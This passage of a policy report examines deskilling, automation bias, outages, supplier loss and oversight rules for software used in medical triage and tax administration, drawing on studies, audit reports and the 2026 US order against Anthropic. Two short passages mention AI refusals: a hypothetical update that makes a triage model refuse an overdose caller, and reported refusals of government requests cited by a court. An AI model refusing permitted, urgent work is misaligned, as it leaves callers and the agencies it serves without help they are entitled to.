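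There are other possible explanations. The researchers didn't assign patients at random, so the unaided patients in the second period may have had fewer adenomas to find, for example if doctors tended to use the software on higher-risk patients. The season also changed, and three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over thousands of examinations. Chance is less likely, since the 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

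Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, which doesn't require laboratory analysis.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
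| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors' performance changed little while they used the software or afterwards. The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while using it, but their detection rate afterwards did not differ significantly from their original rate once the researchers adjusted for which doctor performed each examination. Pedersen and colleagues concluded that the software had caused neither learning nor deskilling.

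The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a modest loss of skill would fit both. The Norwegian study's confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, and the Polish study's interval includes a fall of only two or three percentage points. The Norwegian results also fit no loss at all. Conditions differed too, since the Polish doctors could still use the software with other patients, while the Norwegian doctors lost access to it after about 180 examinations each in the experienced group and fewer than 100 in the other.

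Neither study shows how much skill a nurse loses after using triage software every day for five years. She might lose more than a colonoscopist, who still steers the camera and looks at every part of the bowel, because a nurse who reads a recommendation and confirms it can skip most of the reasoning.

Software may help people who are still learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) report in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with the software later performed better, although the study used existing records and included only six doctors. A triage service could try training people with its software by having them commit to an answer before they see the software's.

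Nobody yet knows how fast triage or audit skills fade. An agency shouldn't assume that they last, and it can find out by measuring its own staff's skills over time.

### When staff accept the software's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output when one should question it. It can affect people who have lost no skill. In a 2023 study in *Radiology*, Thomas Dratsch and co-authors asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. The most experienced group was right 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% of the time when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%. Part of each gap reflects help from the correct suggestions, but radiologists who ignored the suggestions should have done about equally well in both cases.

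There are fewer studies of this kind on telephone triage. A nurse on the phone has less information than a radiologist with an image, and usually less time, so there's little reason to expect the nurse to be better at resisting bad advice from software. But people also reject good advice. French auditors, for example, were reluctant to use their administration's lists. Training staff to distrust software in general would only lead them to reject good advice instead of accepting bad advice.

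Managers can use existing records to estimate the minimum share of a tool's errors that staff miss. Suppose outcome data show that a tool is wrong in 5% of cases, and nurses override it in 2%. Even if every override is correct, the nurses catch at most two in five errors. The share of errors that get through is at least (e − d)/e, where e is the tool's error rate and d is the override rate. The true share will be higher, since some overrides will be mistakes. With a 5% error rate, 98% agreement between staff and the tool means that human review removes less than half of the errors, though a manager may take it as proof that the tool is good.

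### Protecting practice time and data

The simplest way for clinicians to keep their triage skills is to use them, so a triage service could give each clinician one shift in 20 without recommendations on the screen. The software would still run in the background, and if it rated a case as more urgent than the clinician did, its rating would stand until a colleague had checked it. This protects patients and lets the service regularly compare its staff with its software. If unaided calls take 20% longer, these shifts would add about 1% to clinical time.

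The service should judge the results by team and over several months, because with 100 cases, chance alone can move a rate near 28% by nine points in either direction. In the Norwegian study, one experienced doctor's rate fell from 36.1% to 28.5% and another's rose from 14.3% to 27.7%, while the group's average hardly changed. Someone relying on those individual rates might have retrained the wrong doctor.

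Tax agencies can do the same with much less risk. For a few days each quarter, staff could choose which returns and items to examine without seeing scores, and the agency would audit some of their choices. New staff would learn the work, and the results would help the agency judge whether its models beat the methods they replaced. The IRS has largely failed to measure this.

Blind second review tests for automation bias more directly. A second nurse hears the recording or reads the patient's answers without seeing the software's recommendation or the first nurse's decision. A senior clinician then settles any disagreement, using later hospital records where they exist. Suppose the tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 calls. If nurses who see its recommendation correct 20 of them and blind reviewers catch 40, seeing the recommendation probably leads nurses to miss 20 errors they would otherwise have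 caught. Reviewing every call this way would double the work, so a service would review a random few per cent. The service could also slip recordings with known wrong recommendations into training sessions to see who notices, but it shouldn't test staff this way with live patients.

An agency should keep a minimum number of trained staff, even when the software is working well. It should base that number on the minimum service it must provide during an outage. Suppose a regional triage line would need clinicians to assess 2,000 calls a day during an outage, and each can assess 40 in a shift. The line needs 50 clinicians on duty every day. If each works 220 days a year, it must employ about 83. If a tenth leave each year and replacements need six months' training, it should also have about four people in training at any time.

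The IRS's losses suggest setting minimum staffing levels for each function. A total for the whole agency would barely have shown the research unit's 10% loss or the governance team's loss of three-quarters of its staff. Every model in use should have at least two employees who understand it well enough to retrain it or, if a contractor built it, to tell whether the contractor's new version is worse. An agency that can't assign two such employees to a model probably shouldn't deploy it.

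Random audits need protection because, when auditors are scarce, a manager can raise this year's revenue by dropping them. The damage to the models won't appear until later, perhaps under another manager. A pause on new audits, like the one in the IRS's small-business division, would also leave a gap in the data unless random audits were exempt. The agency should therefore set the number of random audits in its budget and publish how many it completed.

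The number of audits a tax agency needs depends on how many groups of taxpayers it wants to measure. To estimate the proportion of returns with an error in one group to within 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, it needs to audit up to 0.25 × (1.96/0.03)² returns, or about 1,070. The US government asked for that precision in its 2018 guidance on improper payments. Ten groups would need about 10,700 audits, close to the size of the IRS's research programme. A small country could audit three or four groups a year in rotation, but its figures for the others would be out of date.

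The agency can also make random audits easier to bear by telling people they were picked by chance, so they don't think they are under suspicion, and by waiving penalties for small honest mistakes.

In triage, the equivalent is to have a clinician ring back a random sample of people who received self-care advice from the software. NHS 111 gave that advice about 1.5 million times in 2025/26, so ringing back one in 200 would mean about 20 calls a day across England. At the earlier example's rate of one missed emergency in 3,600, these calls would find only about two a year, too few to replace linked hospital records as a measure of safety. They would be better at finding common problems, such as a question that callers keep misunderstanding, and would give clinicians practice at triage without the software.

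## Preparing for outages, attacks and the loss of a supplier

Clinicians who regularly practise triage without software can take over when it fails, but the other preparations they need depend on how it fails. The system may stop after a power cut or an attack, or keep running and give wrong answers. The supplier may go bankrupt or drop the product. A government may also ban software that works well. A backup copy helps after a power cut, but it would give the same wrong answers as the original, and a ban would cover the copy too.

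### The attack on an NHS supplier

In August 2022, hackers attacked Advanced, a British company that supplied software to NHS 111 and other health and care services. The *Penalty Notice* (2025) from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gives a timeline. The hackers logged in on the evening of 2 August with a working username and password. According to the ICO's *Advanced Computer Software Group Limited* (2025), the account lacked multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone. Within six hours, the hackers had probably given themselves administrator powers by using a flaw for which Microsoft had released a fix almost two years earlier. About 29 hours after logging in, they began running ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays.

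Advanced took systems offline and rebuilt them. About 658 customers lost access to one or more of nine products for 18 to 284 days, depending on the product. Rebuilding began with Adastra, which NHS 111 services use to manage patients' cases. The hackers could disrupt 111 without touching the NHS Pathways question trees, because a correct disposition is of little use if the handler can't open the patient's case or pass it on.

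Oxford Health, an NHS trust, lost both Adastra and its main system for patient records. Its chief executive told the board that the trust had kept services going "in a sub-optimal manner" and that many staff had worked well beyond their contracted hours. At the end of September, eight weeks after the attack, the records system was still unavailable.

Urgent triage can probably tolerate an interruption of only a few hours, and even the shortest outage lasted far longer. Advanced reconnected its customers one by one, so an organisation's recovery time depended partly on its place in the queue. Neighbouring organisations might have had little help to offer, because many had lost the same software.

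### Denmark's debt-collection system

EFI was a Danish system that automated the collection of unpaid tax, fines and other public debts. It's a well-documented case of a tax administration having to switch off software because its results were wrong, although it wasn't a predictive model.

Denmark began using the debt collection system EFI in 2013. By September 2014, the tax administration was spending 80% of its collection resources on fixing problems and 20% on collecting debts, according to *SKATs forvaltning af restancer*, a report by Rigsrevisionen, the national audit office. DKNyt, a Danish local government news site, reports in *85 mio. kr. kommunal gæld forældet* that about DKK 1.3 billion of debt expired unintentionally in 2014 because nobody had collected it in time. EFI also pursued debts that had already expired. DKNyt's *Rapport: SKATs dyre it-systemer bør droppes* quotes a consultants'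 draft report that found faults nobody would ever be able to repair. The government closed the system in 2015.

The fallback was a temporary organisation that relied largely on manual casework, according to the tax minister's answer to parliament (Lauritzen and Monefeldt, 2015, *FIU Alm.del endeligt svar på spørgsmål 131*). Closing EFI hardly changed how much Denmark collected, because the system had been working so badly that staff did about as well without it. *Rekordhøjt provenu* (2020), from the debt-collection agency Gældsstyrelsen, gives totals of DKK 5.3 billion for both 2014 and 2015, and DKK 5.2 billion for 2016.

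The larger cost came from the years without a good replacement. Public bodies sent about DKK 20 billion of new claims for collection each year. If staff collected 5 to 7 billion a year, uncollected debt would grow by 13 to 15 billion a year, ignoring interest and write-offs. It actually grew by roughly 13 billion a year, from 74.2 billion in August 2015 to about 118 billion at the end of 2018. The minister said nobody could isolate EFI's effect on the total, which is fair, since the economy and the law also affect how many people fall into debt.

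The replacement, an American product called PSRM, was due by the end of 2018. Rigsrevisionen's *Udvikling af det nye inddrivelsessystem og tilslutning af fordringshavere* (2019) found that the tax ministry had underestimated the work and planned too optimistically. Rigsrevisionen (2024) later reported that the ministry didn't expect to connect its own business tax system, the source of about a third of the debt, until 2026 or 2027. Gældsstyrelsen's *Mål- og resultatplan* (2026) still assumes the use of both PSRM and DMI, the old accounting module of EFI. Collection has recovered, and the target for 2026 is DKK 15 billion, but the full replacement has taken more than a decade.

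Bad data was one reason for the delay. EFI had damaged the records of individual debts, so the ministry had to check that claims met legal requirements before it could collect them through PSRM. An agency therefore needs to keep a separate copy of the original facts that its software can't alter. A triage service needs to keep the patient's answers or a recording of the call as well as the disposition, because a nurse can't correct a disposition without knowing what the caller said.

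### When a supplier withdraws

PSRM also shows that a system can lose its supplier's support without an outage. Rigsrevisionen found that the supplier had stopped fixing errors and issuing security updates for the underlying application in February 2024. The system was running stably, so the staff who used it had no reason to notice. Denmark had no plan for moving to a new application and was still preparing to move a large share of its debts onto the old one.

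When a supplier winds down a product, its customers usually have some time to prepare, but they can easily waste it because the product still works. They may have much less time if the supplier goes bankrupt. Babylon, a British company with an AI symptom checker and an online GP practice for NHS patients, collapsed in 2023. Another company bought its UK business and the practice stayed open. But a health service can't rely on finding a buyer, and one interested in the patients may not want to keep the software.

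### An order to stop using a model

On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The order also applied to the departments responsible for health and tax, although the dispute involved neither.

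The same day, the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main list of suppliers (GSA, 2026). Daily Sabah's *US govt agencies move to cease Anthropic use after recent dispute* (2026) reports that by the following Monday the Treasury, which includes the IRS, and the health department had told staff to stop using Claude. The health department suggested ChatGPT and Gemini instead. The State Department moved its in-house chatbot to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that was then almost a year old.

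News reports differ on how long federal agencies had to stop using Anthropic's products. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* describes an immediate stop for most agencies and six months for the Pentagon, whereas Daily Sabah reports that other agencies using the products also had six months. An agency that can't tell which deadline applies to it has to prepare for the shorter one.

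Replacing the model behind a triage tool takes longer than replacing the one behind an office chatbot, which could probably be done safely enough over a weekend. The health service would first have to find out whether the new triage model misses more emergencies, and that takes months. Until then, it would have to choose between using an untested tool and relying on its staff.

The order didn't last for civilian agencies. A California court suspended it on 26 March, and GSA restored Anthropic's products after 27 days. The same court ruled for the company again in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude under another law, but this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (Associated Press, *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). A month later, GSA and Anthropic announced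 a discount for agencies (Business Today, *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*, 2026). The case was still open on 18 November, when the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026).

An order can also cover models that an agency doesn't know it uses. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) advises defence contractors to look for indirect as well as direct uses of Anthropic's technology. Civilian agencies that rely heavily on contractors, such as the IRS, would have to do the same if a later order applied to them.

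### Services built on general-purpose models

An agency that owns a purpose-built model can usually keep running the version it tested. If the agency instead relies on a general-purpose language model hosted by the developer, the developer decides how long each version stays available. Suppose a developer retires every version 18 months after release, and a health service needs six months to compare a new version's triage decisions with those of its staff. Even if testing starts on the day of release, the service can use the tested version for only 12 months. If it also needs to follow patients for a year after the comparison, the version will be retired before the service can use the results.

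Updates can also change a model's behaviour in ways that matter little to most customers. A developer might make a model more likely to refuse to discuss drugs, which could be sensible for the general public. In a triage tool, the same change might cause the tool to refuse to help a caller who describes an overdose, instead of sending an ambulance. The health service would need to test each update on such calls.

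*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the court in the Pentagon case relied on the fact that Anthropic had trained the model and could, in theory, push updates. The government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed version. The court also cited occasions when the model had reportedly refused the government's requests, although Anthropic later resolved those problems. Other developers also train and update their models, so changing supplier would not remove a government's dependence on the developer.

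In 2026, developers also paused some training and withheld some models over safety concerns. This needn't interrupt a model already in use, but an agency that planned to move to the next version before the old one retired could find the new version unavailable.

These risks are greater when many agencies use the same few companies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the Canadian government's first AI register, which lists 409 systems at 42 organisations. Outside vendors developed 38.1% of the systems, and government staff developed 43.3%. Microsoft accounts for 46, about three in ten of the vendors' systems. The paper describes this as concentrated reliance on a few foreign technology providers.

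The register is only a rough measure of dependence. It gives an office translation tool the same weight as a system that screens travellers, and 44% of its entries are still in development. It may also understate concentration among suppliers, because a department can build a chatbot itself on a foreign company's language model. To judge the risk, an overseer would need to know which model each important function uses, who can switch it off and what would replace it.

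### Which fallback covers which failure

| Fallback | System stops | Wrong answers | Supplier withdraws | Government order |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copy of the same software on separate machines | Yes | No | For a while | No |
| Earlier version of the software | If stored separately | If the fault is recent | For a while | No |
| Second supplier using the same underlying model | Unless the model itself is down | Often not | Unless the model's developer withdraws | No |
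| Second supplier using a different model | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually |
| Trained staff with simple forms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trained staff are the only fallback that helps with all four failures, though they can't always handle the full caseload or keep going for long. The software options mainly provide temporary cover. A triage service might use a separate copy of the system during an afternoon's outage and keep a second supplier for longer losses, with clinicians taking calls during the switch to either one.

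### Running a fallback exercise

To find out how many cases staff can handle without the model, managers have to take it away for a few hours, because a written plan doesn't show this.

1. Choose one site and a quiet shift. Later exercises should include a busy evening, because a service that copes at three on a Tuesday afternoon may not cope on a Sunday night.
2. Tell staff that exercises will happen during the year, but not on which day. If managers announce the date, they will be tempted to put their most experienced nurses on that shift.
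3. Arrange safety cover. The model keeps running where front-line staff can't see it, and a separate team of clinicians steps in if it rates a case as more urgent than the staff did. The team also ends the exercise if waits pass an agreed limit.
4. Record how many cases staff finish per hour, how long people wait, how many give up and how many urgent cases staff miss. Any real emergency that the safety team had to catch counts as a miss. The cases that the safety team handles don't count towards the staff's total.
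5. Compare the results with the minimum service, fix the biggest gap and run the exercise again.

Suppose 90 callers ring in an hour and clinicians working without the software finish 60 calls. The queue grows by 30 an hour. If clinicians take callers in order, someone who rings t hours into the outage waits 30t ÷ 60 hours. If the minimum service standard is to reach everyone within two hours, staff can meet it for people who ring in the first four hours of the outage.

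The same calculation gives managers a way to compare repairs:

| Repair | Calls needing a clinician, per hour | Calls finished per hour | Time until waits reach two hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90 | 60 | 4 hours |
| More clinicians on call | 90 | 75 | 10 hours |
| Handlers settle 20 simple calls an hour with a printed checklist | 70 | 60 | 12 hours |
| Both | 70 | 75 | No limit from the queue |

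The checklist helps slightly more than the extra clinicians and costs much less, provided that handlers can recognise a simple call. The exercise should also test whether they can.

A short exercise includes too few emergencies to estimate reliably how often staff miss them. In four hours, staff would finish 240 calls, and if 3% were emergencies, there would be only about seven. The service should also test staff on recordings of past calls with known outcomes. If they recognise 180 of 200 emergencies without the software, their true recognition rate is probably between 85% and 93%.

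An exercise at one site also makes an outage look easier than it is, because other sites can take the overflow. Hundreds of organisations lost access to Advanced's products at the same time. Managers should therefore run exercises without help from services that use the same supplier.

The exercise may harm someone, since patients wait longer and the safety team could also miss a case. The first few exercises should be short, and managers should postpone one if the service is already struggling. But managers need to know if staff can't safely work without the model for two planned hours with a second team watching, because an unplanned outage would be much more dangerous.

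A tax administration can run most of its exercises on copies of its data. Staff could screen one day's refund claims using only the old fixed rules, without releasing any money, and compare the frauds they catch with those the model catches. The days when staff choose audits without seeing scores can also serve as exercises. Accidental delays provide evidence too. FedScoop's *IRS inventories rose in 2026 following staff cuts, programming delay* (2026) reports that IRS programming for paper returns wasn't ready until mid-February, and that the agency's inventory of unfinished work rose from 1.9 million to 2.4 million by the end of the month. Inventories normally rise during the filing season, so the delay explains only part of the increase, but the IRS could use its daily counts to estimate how fast paper returns pile up.

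To prepare for a government order, managers could run a different exercise. They would name one AI developer and give every office and contractor two days to list the products that use its models. Products found only after the deadline are the most likely to cause trouble.

### Contract terms and what they cost

An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs, so it should settle the terms for leaving a supplier then.

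The contract should let the agency export its data, including each case's original facts, the software's output, the version used and the final outcome. Staff should load a sample into another system every year, because otherwise they may not discover a missing field until the supplier has gone. These measures cost little and are worth including in almost every contract.

When a contractor builds a model for one agency, the agency should also receive the model, its code, its training data and its thresholds. A company that sells a general-purpose model is unlikely to hand it over, but the agency can still keep the instructions it wrote for the model and its own test cases. The agency could instead choose a model that its developer publishes for anyone to run. Nobody else could then retire the agency's copy, but the agency would need its own computers and specialists, and the model might be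 less capable.

A version freeze stops the supplier from changing the model until the agency has tested the new version. The freeze should cover the model's behaviour but not security repairs to the software around it. Advanced's customers suffered partly because the company had gone without such repairs, and PSRM no longer gets them. A freeze also makes the agency wait for improvements, and the supplier may charge for keeping an old version running.

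The notice period should be at least as long as the agency needs to buy, install and test a replacement. If buying and installing it takes 120 days and shadow running takes another 60, a 90-day notice period is too short. No contract can guarantee notice of a government order, which may take effect the same day.

Auditors need access to the supplier's security arrangements and recovery tests as well as its invoices. Rigsrevisionen found that weak oversight of a supplier's security in a Danish customs system raised the risk that staff couldn't restore data after a crash. Waiting for a regulator to punish the supplier is a poor substitute for these checks. The ICO fined Advanced £3.08 million, its first fine on a company that handles data for others, according to TechRadar's *NHS IT supplier hit with major fine following ransomware attack*. The fine came more than two and a half years after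 the attack. It amounts to about £4,700 for each of the 658 customers, but they don't receive the money.

A tested second supplier is usually the most expensive precaution. Suppose a standby contract costs £1.5 million a year, including regular tests, and cuts the time to replace a lost supplier from 120 days to ten. If the chance of such a loss is 3% a year, the contract avoids an average of 3.3 days a year without a working system, at a cost of about £455,000 for each day avoided. If overtime and temporary staff would cost £300,000 a day during an outage, the contract is worth buying only if the agency values the remaining harm to the public at more than £155,000 a day. That seems likely for urgent triage but probably not for audit selection, which can wait for months.

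Pricing can make a standby cheaper. Under the GSA agreement announced in October 2026, agencies pay Anthropic according to use, with no minimum spending, so an agency that kept Claude in reserve would pay mainly for testing it. The agreement follows an offer of $1 per user, due to expire on 31 October, and Business Today describes the change as a shift to usage-based billing. An agency that had built a busy service on the $1 price could face a much larger bill, so a contract should also limit how fast the price can rise.

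The £1.5 million could instead pay for about 25 nurses at £60,000 each. They would be useful every day and could handle urgent calls under a government order or while a second supplier's tool was being tested. A triage service that can afford only one of the two should usually hire the nurses.

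## Deciding who checks the system and with what powers

After three or four years without incident, a manager who needs to save money may decide that the service no longer needs those nurses. The nurses may see the danger, but they work for that manager. So someone outside the service also has to check it, with the power to find out which systems it uses, examine their data and results, and stop any that are unsafe. The EU, the US, Canada and Britain all have rules that provide some of these powers, but few cover triage and tax equally well.

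### Rules in the EU and the US

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including triaging patients in emergency care, classifying emergency calls and setting the priority of ambulances. The supplier of such a system must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data and design it so that people can oversee it. An ambulance service using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep the logs, and suspend its use if it becomes dangerous.

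A tool that sorts requests for GP appointments might not count as emergency triage, even though some of those requests will turn out to be emergencies. It could still be high-risk as a medical device if it needs approval from an outside body.

The Act's list of high-risk uses has no entry for choosing tax audits. It has a law enforcement category, but according to a recital (an explanatory passage before the Act's articles), that category doesn't include AI for tax authorities' administrative proceedings. A model that ranks ordinary returns is therefore probably not high-risk, while one that helps to build a criminal case may be. Recitals only guide interpretation, and other parts of the list can still apply to a tax authority. For example, the Dutch tax administration's model for childcare allowance would probably now fall under the entry for AI that assesses whether people qualify for essential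 public benefits.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Until then, overseers in the EU mostly have to rely on older laws, such as those on medical devices and data protection.

In the US, federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, safety or access to important services. AI can be high-impact even if an official makes the final decision.

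In its policy, the IRS (2026) lists the uses of AI that it presumes are high-impact. The list includes AI that "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer faces an audit or which parts of a return the audit covers, and AI that diagnoses patients or assesses their risk. A manager can decide that a listed use isn't high-impact but has to justify the decision, and an internal board has the final say.

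Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it and assess its likely effects, including how its expected benefit compares with existing ways of doing the work. Once the system is in use, the agency must monitor it, train the staff who work with it, and give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply, and they must safely stop using any high-impact AI that falls short.

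The memorandum doesn't apply to software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover an American version of NHS Pathways. It requires an independent reviewer for each assessment, but that reviewer works for the same agency. It also lets agencies exempt pilots "of limited scale and duration", without giving a number for either.

The waiver rule may be weakest for the systems on which a state depends most. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". IRS staff can't approve their own waivers. Treasury's chief AI officer has to approve them and certify every year that they are still necessary. Even so, the second ground is easiest to argue when an agency can't work without the model. If a test would take refund screening offline in February, officials could truthfully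 say that it would impede critical operations.

### Rules in Canada and Britain

Canada's rules deal more directly with dependence. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to plan for business continuity and, at higher levels of impact, to have contingency plans. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, a department answers a questionnaire about each system, and the score sets its impact level from 1 (little impact) to 4 (very high impact). Qualified experts must review systems at levels 2 to 4, and the department must publish the review, or a plain summary of it, before the system goes live.

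The directive applies to any system that makes or supports an administrative decision at any point in the process, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. A risk score that an officer only consults could therefore be included. But the directive binds only the federal government. The provinces run most health services, so a provincial triage line would fall outside it.

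The directive's wording on contingency has loosened from "contingency systems and/or processes" in the Government of Canada's 2021 text to "strategies, plans and/or measures" in the 2024 version. A department could arguably satisfy the later wording with a written plan that nobody has rehearsed. Amendments in June 2025 were meant to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*.

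Britain has stricter rules for triage than for tax. Two NHS standards, one for makers of health software and one for the organisations that use it, require a log of the ways the software could harm patients and a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. A named clinician must oversee this work. The standards cover health software in general, so they also apply to triage tools that use fixed question trees.

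Software that helps to diagnose patients may be a medical device, in which case the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency can order it off the market if it proves dangerous. Checks before sale have been weaker, because Britain has let the makers of many symptom checkers place them in the lowest risk class and declare for themselves that the products comply.

The main check on other government software is public disclosure. Under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, departments publish a record of each tool that significantly influences decisions about the public, although they can withhold details that would help fraudsters.

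The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally allows organisations to make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as they tell the people affected and let them contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. Previously, organisations needed one of a few specific grounds. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, including health data, so the change gives HMRC more freedom than it gives the NHS.

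Nathwani (2024) argues that taxpayers need stronger protection when HMRC uses AI. The Institute for Fiscal Studies published this discussion paper, *Artificial intelligence in automated decision-making in tax administration*, before this change, when Britain's codes and standards for government AI weren't specific to tax and taxpayers couldn't enforce them in court. Nathwani distinguishes mechanical decisions, such as a fixed £100 penalty for a late return, from those that need judgment, such as whether to open an enquiry. If a machine-learning model makes a decision that needs judgment, the officer to whom Parliament gave the power is no longer the real decision-maker.

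Nathwani recommends either a law on AI in tax or a charter with standards that HMRC must meet, and expects the government to prefer the charter. Either should require tests before deployment, a period of further testing alongside live use, and annual audits that look at the effect on under-represented taxpayers. A separate law should state that HMRC may use AI for tax decisions, which would protect it from legal challenges. This seems a fair exchange, provided taxpayers can enforce the standards.

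### Missing records at the IRS

The IRS provides the best evidence of how such rules work in practice, because two outside auditors have examined its records. GAO found that the agency's inventory omitted tools such as ID.me's AI, and that 62 of the 126 entries it did contain in June 2025 had at least one fault. More than a quarter of the entries didn't state the expected benefit, so nobody could later use them to judge whether the system had achieved it. Nearly a tenth omitted basic information such as whether the system was already in operation.

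Some systems were missing from the inventory for years. The IRS began work in November 2022 on a tool to identify employees who might misuse its computer systems, but it wasn't listed until June 2025. In early 2025, after losing most of its governance staff, the agency stopped checking the quality of entries. That March it also suspended central reviews of individual projects. Its February 2026 policy brought back an internal review for high-impact uses.

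GAO's account of why entries were missing from the IRS's AI inventory should help other agencies. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew the IRS had rules on AI but didn't realise they applied to contractors' tools. Procurement staff had searched for terms from OMB's guidance, but such searches can miss AI because contracts tend to describe the result the agency wants without mentioning the technology. The staff hadn't reviewed all existing contracts, although the IRS owned software that could search their full text and had listed that software in the inventory.

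The IRS's inventory of AI uses had grown to 225 by December 2025, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. FedScoop reported that Treasury's public list of January 2026 included 61 IRS uses. The public could see only about a quarter of the total, though some of the difference may be ordinary office software, which agencies can leave out.

In September 2026, TIGTA reported on five high-impact systems that the IRS was already using to select its workload. ExecutiveGov's summary of the findings is unflattering:

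- Two of the five had no documented impact assessment.
- The IRS had assessed the other three under older guidance that M-25-21 replaced.
- Four of the five had no documents showing that anyone had tested the quality of the data.
- All five took data from a warehouse whose own web page advises staff not to use it in place of the original systems for operational decisions.

A missing document doesn't prove that a model is bad. IRS staff told TIGTA that they had checked the data and found it suitable, and they may well have, but an outside checker can't tell an unrecorded check from one that never happened. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that the managers responsible acknowledged the value of standard documentation but "did not prioritize" it. Five systems are too few to represent all 225, but documentation was most necessary for these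 five because they help choose whom the IRS pursues.

Agencies had to meet the requirements by April 2026 or stop using the systems. In July, the IRS unit in charge said it was still waiting for guidance from Treasury. In September, the IRS promised to finish assessing its "currently deployed" high-impact systems by November, seven months after the deadline. It had evidently kept using them despite the rule against non-compliant AI. TIGTA and GAO can recommend changes and publish their findings, but they can't order the IRS to switch off a model.

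### Secrecy and the right to challenge

Tax authorities keep their models secret because evaders could use the details. US law doesn't require the IRS to reveal how it selects returns for audit if the Treasury secretary decides that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. British data protection law has a similar exemption, which lets a department withhold a person's risk classification to the extent that disclosing it would stop the system from working effectively.

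Some officials extend this secrecy to their own colleagues. IRS criminal investigators told GAO that they might have left tools out of the internal inventory because an entry would have revealed too much to people outside law enforcement. GAO suggested a brief entry in the main inventory and a fuller one in a separate, restricted inventory. The February 2026 policy similarly lets a unit with very sensitive uses keep its own database, but the unit must report how many uses the database contains and open it to overseers when asked.

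Critics argue that secrecy prevents people from challenging these systems. In 2020, a court in The Hague halted SyRI, a Dutch system that combined government data to find likely benefit and tax fraud. The government had refused to reveal the risk model or how it worked, so the court couldn't verify that the intrusion into people's privacy was justified. In August 2025, a British tribunal ordered HMRC to say whether it used AI to check claims for research tax relief. HMRC had first admitted that it held the information, then refused to confirm or deny this. More modestly, the National Taxpayers Union argues that the public should know how officials decide which uses to withhold from the US inventory and which to call high-impact.

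The risk of disclosure depends on which facts are disclosed, though both sides tend to treat it as all or nothing. If a tax authority announces that online marketplaces report sellers' income, most sellers who hear about it will probably declare more. If it announces that it never questions vehicle costs below $6,000, some people will inflate their claims to just under that amount.

Secrecy also protects audit formulas better than refund filters. Suppose a filter holds any refund claim above a secret limit somewhere between $0 and $16,000. A thief with a supply of stolen identities claims $8,000 on the first return, then $12,000 if the money arrives or $4,000 if it doesn't, and keeps halving the range. After seven returns he knows the limit to within $125. Real filters combine many facts, so he would need more returns, but organised thieves file many. Honest taxpayers file once a year, so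 they are the least able to discover how a refund filter works. Audit formulas are much harder to work out this way, because the agency audits few returns and may take a year or more to start an audit.

A sensible middle course is to give the public, the person affected, and auditors and courts different levels of access. The public would get each system's purpose, data sources and error rates, and the audit rates for different groups. A taxpayer whose refund the agency holds would learn which fact caused the hold. Auditors and courts would see everything in confidence, including the weights and thresholds, which would be withheld from everyone else.

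Confidential access can reveal things that the people affected would never discover alone. An auditor with the list of inputs to the Dutch childcare model could have seen within minutes that it included nationality, which a parent whose allowance had stopped had no way of knowing. A court could also appoint an expert to run a taxpayer's return through the model twice, changing only one fact, and report, without revealing the formula, whether that fact affected the result.

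A taxpayer still can't answer evidence that only the judge has seen, so the court would need to let an expert or a lawyer see the model on her behalf, under a duty of secrecy. Auditors also need routine access, because courts examine only the systems that somebody sues over.

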